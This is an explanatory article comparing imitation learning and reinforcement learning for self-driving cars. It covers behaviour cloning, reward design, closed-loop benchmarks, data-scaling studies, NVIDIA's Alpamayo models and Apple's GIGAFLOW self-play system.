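# Imitating Human Drivers or Learning from Reward: Which Makes Autonomous Driving Safer and More Predictable

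## The two methods and the terms of the comparison

A self-driving car has to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration many times a second. Engineers have mostly written the rules for this by hand. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, describes a growing shift towards learning from data instead. Learning takes two main forms. Imitation learning trains the car's software to reproduce recorded human driving. It goes back to 1988, when a simple neural network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. Reinforcement learning trains the software by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise its total reward, a score that engineers design.

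An unprotected left turn shows the difference between the two methods. In right-hand traffic, the driver has to cross the oncoming lane without a green arrow to hold back the oncoming cars, and so must judge the gaps between them. Taking too small a gap risks a crash, and refusing every gap blocks the junction.

Suppose a recording vehicle captures a person making this turn. The driver creeps forward, lets a van and two cars go by, then turns ahead of a lorry that is still some way off. Imitation learning adjusts the software to act more like that driver did at each moment. After training on thousands of such turns, the software creeps forward and chooses gaps much as people do. It also picks up local habits. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) collected human driving in four cities and noted in *Towards learning-based planning* that drivers in Pittsburgh have their own customs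 about who goes first at a left turn. However, the recordings contain very few turns that went wrong, and *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) counts unprotected left turns themselves among the situations that are rare in driving datasets.

In reinforcement learning, the software learns by trial and error in a simulator instead of copying a driver. At the junction, it first acts almost at random. Pulling out in front of the lorry brings a large penalty, and sitting still brings no credit for progress. Over many attempts, the software learns to choose the gaps that bring the most reward, so its timing need not resemble a person's. Those gaps depend on the reward formula and on how the simulated oncoming cars behave. If those cars always brake for a turning vehicle, the software can learn to pull out and force them to brake.

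### What each method optimises

Both methods train a policy, the function that turns what the car observes into what it does next. Three more terms go with it.

The state, written *s*, describes the scene at one instant. In the *Waymax* simulator (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), it includes the position, heading, velocity and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colour of the traffic lights, and the road and lane boundaries. A real car works from an observation, which covers only part of the state and would miss, for example, a child behind a parked van. The formulas below follow common practice and use *s* for both.

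The action, *a*, is what the car does next. In Waymax it can be an acceleration and a steering curvature. Many policies instead output a planned path for the next few seconds, which a conventional controller then follows.

A demonstration is a recording of human driving, treated as a sequence of states and actions. Recordings often include the car's positions but not the driver's pedal or steering wheel movements. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) therefore search for the steering and acceleration that would have carried the car from each recorded position to the next.

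Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, then solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here π is the policy, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability it gives to action *a* in state *s*. 𝒟 is the collection of demonstrations, and 𝔼 is an average over the state–action pairs in it. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the human's actual action. The logarithm heavily penalizes very low probabilities. A moment in which the policy gave the human's action a probability of 50% contributes −0.69 to the average, while a probability of 1% contributes −4.6. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs.

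The average covers only states that human drivers reached, so training gives the policy no direct guidance for other states. Compounding error begins in those states, when small mistakes take the car somewhere unfamiliar and it makes larger ones. The formula also has no term for harm, so braking half a second late behind a stopped lorry may carry no greater penalty than the same delay on an empty road.

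Other kinds of imitation learning change the objective. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Adversarial imitation trains a second network to distinguish the policy's driving from human driving, and trains the policy until that network no longer can.

Reinforcement learning solves a different problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T},\pi,\rho_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

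Here *t* is the time step, and *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. The starting state comes from a distribution ρ₀. The transition model 𝒯, in practice usually the simulator, determines which state follows each state and action. The average is over all possible drives when π chooses the actions.

The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the further in the future they are. For a car that decides ten times a second, a collision five seconds ahead is 50 steps away. The penalty for that collision keeps about 61% of its weight if γ = 0.99 but only about 0.5% if γ = 0.9, which is too little to have much effect on the policy's actions at that point.

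Everything the designer wants from the car must be expressed in *R*. Lu and colleagues use a simple reward with two terms. The first is zero when the car is at least one metre from the nearest other vehicle and drops by one point per metre inside that distance, so a gap of 0.4 metres gives −0.6. The second works in much the same way for the edge of the road, with a minimum of −2. A car that never moved would score zero, the maximum, on both terms as long as no other vehicle came near it. Lu and colleagues can omit progress from the reward because their policy also learns from demonstrations. According to Chen and colleagues, typical driving rewards encourage progress as well as collision avoidance.

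The reinforcement-learning formula averages over the states that the policy itself brings about, including bad ones. The car must be allowed to do dangerous things to learn that they are dangerous, so almost all driving research of this kind has stayed in simulation, as Chen and colleagues point out. Researchers then have to decide how the simulated traffic moves. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained drive the other vehicles. Log replay and simple rules are the common alternatives.

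### Open loop, closed loop and the other cars

In an open-loop test, the policy receives what a human driver saw at each moment of a recording and outputs a path. The test measures how far that path is from the one the human took, and the recording then continues regardless of the policy's output. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the policy's output, so each action changes the policy's next input.

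Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree at the left turn. Suppose the human let three cars pass and the policy would have gone safely after the second. An open-loop test records a large error, while a closed-loop test lets the car go and checks whether anything hits it. A policy can also stay within centimetres of the human path at every recorded moment in an open-loop test, yet drift off the road in a closed-loop test, where its errors carry forward. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move from offline measures to closed-loop tests. The distinction also applies to training, since behaviour cloning trains in open loop and reinforcement learning of the kind described here trains in closed loop.

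A closed-loop test still needs other road users, and the easiest way to supply them is log replay, in which everyone repeats their recorded movements. Their behaviour is human, but they cannot react to the tested car. If it turns a second earlier than the recorded driver did, an oncoming driver who would have braked continues as recorded. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, conclude that replayed traffic heavily overstates how aggressive real drivers are.

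The usual reactive alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula for following the car in front. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised it to study motorway jams. It sets a vehicle's acceleration from three quantities: its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead (a different *s* from the state above), and the closing speed Δ*v*:

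$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\,\big(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\big),\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The driver accelerates at *a* from a standstill and less strongly as the speed approaches the desired speed *v*₀. The exponent δ sets how quickly the acceleration falls. The desired gap to the car ahead, *s**, reduces the acceleration further. It is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, a time gap *T* multiplied by the speed, and a term that grows when the driver is closing in on the car ahead. The constant *b* is a comfortable braking rate.

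*Flow* (2017) lists typical values: *v*₀ = 30 m/s, *T* = 1 s, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 1.5 m/s², δ = 4 and a minimum distance of 2 m. With these values, the desired gap for a car doing 15 m/s behind another at the same speed is 17 metres. If the actual gap is 34 metres, the car speeds up at about 0.7 m/s². If the car in front is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap rises to nearly 48 metres, and at the same 34-metre distance the follower brakes at about 1 m/s².

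The model has no lane changes or intentions, and it responds only to what is ahead on its own path. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, note that IDM cars ignore a vehicle in the next lane even where the lanes are about to merge, then brake as soon as it enters theirs. Montali and colleagues call such traffic overly accommodating. The choice of simulated traffic therefore affects the outcome of the left turn. A driver who goes early or barges in is likely to fare worse among replayed cars than among IDM cars, which are apt to brake.

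### What "safer" and "predictable" can mean

The simplest meaning of "safer" is fewer collisions. Waymax counts a collision whenever the outlines of two road users overlap when seen from above, regardless of who caused it. Collision counts need to be paired with a measure of progress because, as Montali and colleagues observe, a policy that never moves can have a collision rate of zero.

"Safer" can also mean fewer at-fault collisions, meaning those that a benchmark's rules attribute to the tested car. Karnchanachari and colleagues count a collision as at-fault when the car hits something stationary, hits a road user in front of it, or hits one in an adjacent lane while changing lanes. They do not count it when another vehicle hits the car from behind, or hits its side while it is stationary. Suppose the car starts the left turn but stops partway, across the oncoming lane, and a van hits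 it. Waymax records a collision, but the at-fault rule does not blame the car, even though a competent human driver would not have stopped there.

Finally, "safer" can mean less severe collisions, and severity depends on who gets hit and how fast. Simulator scores measure this crudely. Karnchanachari and colleagues give zero for a whole scenario after an at-fault collision with a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle, and halve the score for hitting a single object such as a traffic cone. The score does not depend on impact speed, so a collision at 2 m/s lowers it as much as one at 15 m/s, though the car has 56 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. A policy could have more collisions than another and still injure fewer people.

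"Predictable" means different things to other road users and to the people who build the car. Other road users find the car predictable if they can anticipate its next manoeuvre. The oncoming driver at the left turn needs to know whether the car will go now or wait, and will judge by what human drivers usually do. For this reason, Lu and colleagues worry that a policy trained on reward alone may be technically safe but unnatural, and may get stuck where drivers rely on shared conventions to coordinate.

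For engineers, a car is predictable if they can say in advance, with good reason, how it will behave in a given kind of situation. A handwritten rule such as "turn only if the next oncoming car is at least seven seconds away" meets that standard. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes rule-based planners as interpretable for this reason. Karnchanachari and colleagues consider learned planners hard to certify because they lack formal guarantees. That objection applies to a neural network whether it learned from people or from reward.

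A car can be predictable to its engineers but not to other drivers, or the reverse. The engineer who wrote the seven-second rule knows exactly what the car will do, but the driver waiting behind it doesn't know why it passes up one good gap after another. A cloned policy may behave as everyone expects at an ordinary junction, but its engineers may not know what it would do if a fallen tree blocked half the road.

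### The test beds

Public research on the two methods leans on a few shared test beds, and they measure different things.

CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders camera images of invented towns, so a policy can drive in it from pixels to steering in closed loop. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced the simulator in *CARLA* and used it to compare a conventional modular system, an imitation learner and a reinforcement learner.

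nuPlan starts from real traffic: 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Dauner and colleagues drew from it the test set known as val14, with 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in 14 types, among them the start of a left turn. Policies receive a detailed map and the true positions of everything around them, so errors of perception play no part. In closed loop the other vehicles either replay their logs or follow IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay theirs. An at-fault collision with a road user, leaving the drivable area or failing to make progress brings a score of zero; otherwise the score combines time to collision, progress, respect for the speed limit and comfort.

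Hallgarten and colleagues built InterPlan because val14 consists largely of ordinary driving. They modified nuPlan scenes to make 80 harder scenarios, ten of each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked cars to edge around, parked cars to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. Some of the simulated drivers are assertive and give way only once the tested car has fully entered their lane. The tested car scores zero if it gets stuck behind an obstacle.

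*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains tracks of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from several cities, selected for their interactions. Waymax turns these tracks into short closed-loop simulations. It checks for collisions and for leaving the road or the route, and it measures progress relative to the recorded driver. Its built-in IDM cars follow their recorded paths and adjust only their speed.

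The Waymo sim-agents test uses the same recordings to measure how closely a policy's traffic resembles human traffic. The policy must move every road user in a scene, up to 128 of them, for eight seconds, and repeat this several times. The score estimates how likely the real recording would be if the policy had generated it, using nine measures that cover motion, interaction with others and position on the map. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) contrasts this test with nuPlan, whose metrics mostly check whether driving stays within fixed safety limits. A high realism score means that the policy drives like people, including their collisions and near misses, although the test gives collisions extra weight.

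NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The policy receives real camera and laser data once and produces a four-second plan (*NAVSIM*, 2024). A simulator carries out the plan among replayed traffic, and the score is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, time to collision and comfort. The policy cannot correct its plan along the way. Version 2 partly addresses this by adding a second stage, in which the policy must plan again from synthetic views prepared in advance (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). The views nearest to where its first plan ended count the most. Version 2 also does not penalise a violation that the human driver also committed.

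## The case for copying human drivers

The first argument for imitation is that examples are plentiful. People do almost all of their driving without hitting anything, and a car with cameras can record how. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving from the robotaxi company Waymo. Safety drivers, the trained staff at the wheel of Waymo's test cars, drove all 5.6 million miles themselves. The recordings include roadworks, emergency vehicles, and encounters where the driver and a pedestrian or cyclist have to settle who goes first.

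Advocates of imitation say that nobody can write down the rules of driving. An engineer who tried would have to specify, for example, how much a car should slow down to show someone that they can cross, and how long it should wait before going ahead if they don't. A human driver's demonstration contains a workable answer, even if the driver could not explain it.

Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation also needs no reward formula, as Xu and colleagues point out, so nobody has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth an extra half-metre of clearance. It needs no simulated traffic either, because the other people in a recording were reacting to a real car. Training therefore takes less computation. Behaviour cloning needs only the recording, whereas the reinforcement learning stage in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, needs several attempts at each scene and a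 score for every attempt. NVIDIA judged this too computationally demanding to run on all of its driving data.

The supply of demonstrations grows further if models can also learn from the road users around the recording car. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the other road users in Waymo's recordings, then tested how well those models predicted Waymo's own drivers. Ten miles of observing others improved predictions as much as two or three miles of direct demonstration by those drivers. But Waymo's cars recorded all the observations on the same streets and in the same traffic, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

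Engineers have trained networks to copy human drivers since at least 1988, when Dean Pomerleau built the steering network ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2016 NVIDIA built a much larger successor, DAVE-2, which turned camera images directly into control commands, with no separate stages for finding other vehicles or planning a path. Xu and colleagues credit both systems with showing that a network trained on data could replace handwritten rules, but add that both handled rare situations and new surroundings poorly. Copying is still the usual way to train a driving network. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes most training recipes as open loop, for example fine-tuning a model to match recorded driving.

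### Choosing one path at a fork

Copying runs into trouble when good drivers do different things in the same situation. Suppose a road forks and nothing in view shows which way the driver means to go. Half of the recorded drivers go left and half go right. Twenty metres on, the left lane is 3 metres to the left of the starting line and the right lane 3 metres to the right. A network that has to output a single sideways position *y*, and is trained on the squared distance from the recorded one, minimises

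$$\tfrac12(y+3)^2+\tfrac12(y-3)^2=y^2+9$$

The minimum is at *y* = 0, between the lanes, where there may well be a barrier. A less even split helps only a little. If 90% of drivers go left, the minimum moves to 2.4 metres left, which is 60 centimetres off the centre of the lane. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by the research lab KE:SAI, describes this averaging at junctions and forks. Giving the network a route settles which branch to take, but the same problem comes back at unprotected left turns, where some drivers go ahead of an oncoming lorry and others wait for it. The average is a car that creeps out into the lorry's path.

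One solution, used by Baniodeh and colleagues, is to divide movement into a fixed set of small displacements and have the network give each a probability. At the fork, about half the probability goes to displacements that lead left and half to those that lead right. The planner draws one at random according to these probabilities. Each later draw depends on the earlier ones, so a car that has started left keeps going left.

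Diffusion and flow matching keep positions continuous. Both start from random noise and turn it into a path over several steps. The flow-matching planner in *Alpamayo-R1* trains on mixtures of a recorded path *a* and random noise ε:

$$a_t=t\,a+(1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the human's path. The network receives the scene, the mixture and *t*, and learns to predict *a* − ε, the direction from the noise to the path. To plan, the car starts with fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in about ten small steps.

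The network still learns an average, but only over the paths that could have produced the mixture it is given. In the fork example, with noise from a standard bell curve, the mixture at *t* = 0 contains no information about the branch, so the first step points towards the middle. If the mixture lies half a metre to the right halfway through, it could have come from the right-hand path with a noise value of −2 or from the left-hand path with a value of +4. The first is about 400 times as likely, so the predicted direction points firmly to the right and the plan ends up in the right-hand lane. In the same way, a mixture half a metre to the left leads to the left-hand lane. Over many draws, about half of the plans take each branch and almost none end up in between.

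*Alpamayo-R1* compares a flow-matching planner with one that picks from a learned list of path pieces. It tests both in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, which rebuilds recorded streets in 3D to render camera views from new positions. The flow-matching planner drove 1.27 km between at-fault incidents, compared with 0.59 km for the other, and kept 97% of its paths within a comfortable range of acceleration, compared with 44%. Since both planners can represent both branches of a fork, the difference probably comes more from smooth, drivable output than from committing to one path.

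A planner that can produce many plans still has to pick one. In Waymo's closed-loop tests, the planner draws 128 plans and keeps the one with the smallest average distance to all the others, after a small adjustment in favour of plans that make more progress. If 70 plans go left and 58 go right, it picks a left-hand plan. It always picks one of the plans it drew, so this step does not bring back the averaging problem.

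### How much more data helps

If copying works, more recordings should produce better driving. Researchers test this by training the same kind of model at many sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple camera-based policy at NVIDIA on ten datasets, from 16 hours up to 8,192, each twice the size of the one before. They measured how far the policy's predicted position was from the human's three seconds ahead. With the largest error set to 1 and *x* for the hours of data, their curve is

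$$\text{error}=0.543+1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

Each doubling of the data removes about 24% of the error above the floor of 0.543. At 8,192 hours the error is about 0.58, so on this fit even unlimited data would reduce it by only another 7% or so. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000 more. They add that their estimates tended to be optimistic.

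Part of that floor comes from the size of the model. A version with 31.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the original 18.4-million-parameter version trained on 8,192 hours. The manoeuvre matters too. With more data, lane keeping improved fastest and lane changes more slowly, while turns, which made up only 5.2% of the data, began to level off at the largest dataset size.

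The closed-loop results were much weaker. Naumann and colleagues tested the policies on simulated highways with little traffic, where the main difficulty was staying on the road. The average distance a policy drove before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 km. Neither a larger planning network nor training images altered to look more like the simulator helped. The researchers attributed this partly to compounding error. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites the study as showing steady closed-loop gains from more data, which is true only up to 256 hours. It proposes getting more out of each recording through world modelling, in which the model also learns to predict how the scene will develop, because a recorded path alone contains little information about the scene.

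Waymo's study gives imitation better support. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The models received road layouts and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, and predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. The researchers looked for the best way to use a given amount of computation, *C*. The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples in proportion to *C*^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

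For the same computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and it needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is because recordings consist mostly of uneventful driving, such as going straight, so it takes a great many hours of them to provide enough examples of anything else. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also suggests that data is the constraint. On Waymo's much smaller public dataset, larger models brought significant gains only when there was enough data to train them.

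Baniodeh and colleagues then gave the models a route and had them drive 30-second scenes in closed loop, among a mixture of replayed cars and simulated drivers trained by imitation. Failures fell as training computation rose, but the improvement levelled off. A scene counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or travelled much more or much less far than the human driver had. The failure count therefore measures resemblance to people as well as safety, and it could have fallen largely because the models matched the human drivers' pace more closely. The researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a law. They suspect that the levelling-off reflects limited data, overlapping training examples and a coarse description of each scene.

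The two studies differ in too many ways to show why only one found lasting closed-loop gains. Waymo's policies received the positions of other road users directly, chose from 128 plans at every step, and were made larger as their training data grew. NVIDIA's policies worked from a single camera image and produced one path. It seems that scale can improve closed-loop driving, but adding hours of training data to an otherwise unchanged policy may not help.

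The kind of driving in the training data matters, as well as the number of hours. Zheng and colleagues (2024) assembled 30,000 hours of driving in 23 types of scenario and, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. Xu and colleagues propose scoring each scenario before working on it. A scenario would score higher the more dangerous it is, the less certain the current policy is about it, and the less it resembles the existing training data. The scores would need constant updating, because a scenario stops being useful once the policy has mastered it.

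### Alpamayo, a large system built on imitation

*Alpamayo-R1* describes the first of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, later renamed Alpamayo 1. Its data comes from 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities across 25 countries. NVIDIA starts with a vision-language model, a network that can already answer questions about images and video, and trains it to drive in three stages. The first two stages use imitation.

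In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce the human's path over the next 6.4 seconds. The path consists of 64 points, each with an acceleration and a curvature, or 128 numbers in total. NVIDIA rounds these numbers to a fixed set of values, and the model learns to give high probability to the human's values, as in the behaviour-cloning formula. The flow-matching planner learns the same paths in continuous form, and only this planner produces the path when the car drives.

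The second stage trains Alpamayo on 700,000 clips, each with a short written explanation of the driver's decision, such as stopping at an all-way stop to let two cars through. Annotators may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that the model doesn't learn to explain its actions by things it could not yet have seen. Alpamayo learns to produce the explanation and then the path the human drove. This is still imitation of human driving, but other AI models generated most of the explanations, and people wrote or checked only about a tenth of them.

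The third stage is reinforcement learning. Its reward covers the quality of the explanation, whether the path matches it, and the path itself. Part of the reward still depends on staying close to what the human driver did.

NVIDIA tested the effect of the explanations in 75 difficult AlpaSim scenes. The model trained on them left the road in 11% of scenes (±2 points), compared with 17% (±3) for a model fine-tuned on paths alone. The rate of close encounters with other road users was 3% rather than 4%, a difference well within the margin of error, and the distance between at-fault incidents was nearly the same. The test excluded incidents more than 4 metres from the recorded path, so it provides little evidence of how the models drive once they have strayed that far.

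Alpamayo also had diminishing returns from more data. In a smaller version of the model, increasing the training set from 100,000 video segments to 500,000 reduced the open-loop error from 1.016 metres to 0.880, but increasing it to 2 million reduced the error only to 0.874. NVIDIA used the same number of training steps for each set, so longer training on the largest set might have reduced the error further.

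Later versions of Alpamayo suggest that extra hours have not been the main source of progress. NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info* reports that Alpamayo 1.5 had the same 80,000 hours of driving as its predecessor, yet its AlpaSim score rose from 0.73 to 1.37. Among other changes, it had a newer vision-language model and further reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports that the next model had about 115,000 hours and more than three times as many parameters. It scored 1.50, but its margin of error overlaps with that of Alpamayo 1.5. These results do not count against imitation itself, since KE:SAI's policy, trained only by imitation on about 1,800 hours of public data, beat both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim.

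### Whether a copy can beat its teachers

One objection to imitation is that a policy trained to match human drivers can drive no better than they do, and people crash. Supporters have two replies.

Developers can choose which drivers to copy. Waymo's study used only its safety drivers. NVIDIA's human annotators discard clips in which the recorded car drives illegally or unsafely, but they check only the clips for which people write explanations, not the full 80,000 hours. KE:SAI thinks NVIDIA probably picked those hours from more than a million. Careful selection sacrifices some of the abundant data that makes imitation attractive, because nobody has vetted the passing drivers who are free to record.

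Drivers' lapses also tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 recorded drivers come up behind the same stopped lorry. Ninety-seven brake in good time, and three are looking elsewhere and brake late. Behaviour cloning teaches the policy to give late braking a probability of about 3%. If the car draws one plan at random, it brakes late about as often as the recorded drivers did. If it draws 128 plans and keeps the most central, as Waymo's planner does, it will almost always brake in good time. The result can be steadier than any single driver in the data, because different people lose concentration at different moments. A bad habit that most drivers share will remain, since the most central plan has it too.

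Both replies depend on having plenty of similar recordings. If the data contains only two cases of a mattress falling off a van, and one driver swerved while the other braked, the policy has no consensus to learn from. Careful selection can even make this shortage worse. It may discard a clip in which the driver drifts towards the kerb and then corrects, because the drift is bad driving, even though the clip is one of the few recordings of how to recover.

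## The case for learning from reward

A policy that learns by trial and error can learn to correct its mistakes without recorded examples of recoveries. Early in training, its own errors often make it drift towards the kerb, and each time it can practise steering back.

Supporters of reinforcement learning add that the policy learns the consequences of its actions. *DriveZero* (2026), a report by the carmaker Xiaomi on a driving system trained without human demonstrations, notes that a recording contains only one outcome per scene, even where several actions would have been fine. Suppose that drivers in the recordings usually slow down at a certain kind of junction, and that the car ahead of them is usually slowing too. A cloned policy can fit these recordings by responding to the junction, the car, or both. A reward-trained policy that responds only to the junction will eventually hit a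 slowing car somewhere else and lose points for it.

A simulator can also produce dangerous situations on demand, without putting anyone at risk. Such situations are rare in recordings, and Wu and colleagues argue that larger fleets fill the gap only slowly. In Xiaomi's system, for example, each car ahead of the learner has a 3% chance of braking to a standstill, at up to 10 m/s² and on average about four seconds into the scene. Most human drivers meet an emergency stop like that at most a handful of times in their lives.

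Finally, a policy trained on reward is limited by its reward formula and simulator rather than by human skill. Programs trained by self-play have beaten the best human players at Go, and supporters see no reason why driving should be different. Xiaomi shows scenes in which the human driver hesitates or stays still on a clear road, while its own system moves off and keeps a safe distance from everyone. These scenes are weaker evidence than a won game of Go, because the driver may have been slow or may have noticed something missing from the recorded data.

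### One round of training

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training system built at Apple. Several later systems follow its method, so its settings are a good example of how self-play works.

The GIGAFLOW simulator starts each round by choosing one of 128 maps, which it makes by stretching, skewing and mirroring eight synthetic towns. It then places between 1 and 150 road users at random on the roads and gives each a random size, from a pedestrian's footprint to a seven-metre vehicle.

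Each road user gets a destination, often with waypoints, and its own reward weights. One may lose more than 3 points for a collision, while another loses almost nothing. The policy receives the weights of the road user it is controlling, so a single network can learn to drive both cautiously and aggressively.

Every 0.3 simulated seconds, the same network runs for every road user. Its input includes the nearby road, the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 other road users, but not their destinations or reward weights. The network assigns a probability to each of 12 actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration. The simulator then draws one action per road user from these probabilities, moves everyone, checks for collisions and calculates each road user's reward.

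These steps go into a buffer, and training updates the policy once the buffer is full, as *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. The update method is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It needs a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward a road user will collect from a given state onwards. Comparing the critic's estimates before and after an action shows whether things went better or worse than expected:

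$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the critic's estimate for state *s*, *r*ₜ is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor, which GIGAFLOW sets to 0.999. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.8 points for a car waiting to turn left. The car then pulls out in front of a lorry. Nothing has hit it yet, so the reward for this step is zero, but the critic's estimate falls to −1.5. This gives δ ≈ −2.3, which marks the action as bad before the impact.

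PPO combines the values of δ over the following steps into one number for each action, the advantage *A*. It then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

$$\min\big(\kappa A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\kappa,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where κ is the new probability of the action divided by its probability when the road user took it, and "clip" keeps κ between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had a probability of 10% and turned out well, the update raises that probability but gains nothing by pushing it beyond 12%. If the action turned out badly, the update gains nothing by going below 8%. The limits are there because the advantages describe driving under the old policy, and become a poor guide once the policy has changed a lot.

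The simulator then runs the new policy in every road user and fills the buffer again.

As the policy improves, most of the buffer becomes orderly driving in a straight line, for which the critic's predictions are already accurate. GIGAFLOW discards steps with an advantage close to zero, about 80% of the total, which raised the training speed from 0.53 million steps a second to 1.2 million. In a shorter training run without the filter, the policy also drove worse and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time. Uneventful driving is a problem for imitation too, as Waymo's researchers suspected, but a simulator can discard most of its driving and generate more, while recordings are expensive to replace.

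### Traffic that improves with the learner

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes road users that act at random and crash often at the start of training. A car turning left meets oncoming vehicles that wander, stop or leave the road, and it gets across largely by luck. The same network drives the turning car and the oncoming vehicles, so they improve together. The oncoming vehicles begin to stay in their lanes, keep up their speed and head for their own destinations. The turning car now has to judge gaps in steady traffic, a harder task that nobody had to design. Wu and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum.

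Cusumano-Towner and colleagues followed this process in a test where an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. They measured training in road-user steps, meaning one decision by one road user:

| Training steps | Behaviour at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Vehicles leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Vehicles avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
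| 5 billion | Merging appears, but vehicles in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Vehicles in the leftmost lane sometimes get through |
| 100 billion | Every vehicle gets through without incident |

The policy took longer to master a second test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights. It learned right turns first, then unprotected left turns and U-turns. All the vehicles succeeded reliably only after a trillion steps.

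Self-play also makes barging in less rewarding than it is among Intelligent Driver Model cars, which simply brake. In GIGAFLOW, some oncoming drivers have a strong incentive to avoid a collision and others have almost none. The learner cannot see which is which, so it risks a collision if it forces its way across.

However, the self-play curriculum eventually stops getting harder. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* notes that most of self-play's successes have come in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A Go opponent that improves will look for new weaknesses, but drivers mostly share an interest in not crashing, so better drivers can make the traffic easier. Copies of one policy can also settle into habits that work only among themselves, including some that human drivers would not expect. Designers of self-play systems therefore add drivers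 that behave differently from the learner.

### GIGAFLOW's reward, variety and scale

GIGAFLOW's designers did not have to write rules for driving, only to decide what to reward. The main terms are:

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | +1 | fixed |
| Collision | −(*w* + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −*w* | 0 to 3 |
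| Crossing a stop line on red | −*w* | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | −*w* per step for each limit | 0 to 0.1 |
| Moving forwards faster than 2.5 m/s | up to +0.0025 per second | fixed |

Smaller reward terms encourage the policy to stay aligned with its lane and near its centre, and discourage reversing. None of them specifies how large a gap to accept at a left turn or when to let someone merge, so the policy has to learn these from the consequences of its actions.

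The reward weights determine how the policy drives. A road user with the highest collision weight loses 4.5 points for hitting something at 15 m/s, more than it gains from reaching four destinations. With the lowest weight, it loses 1.5 points for the same collision. After training, engineers can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network. For example, lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run red lights. This gives engineers some control over the policy's general behaviour, but does not let them predict what the car will do at a particular junction.

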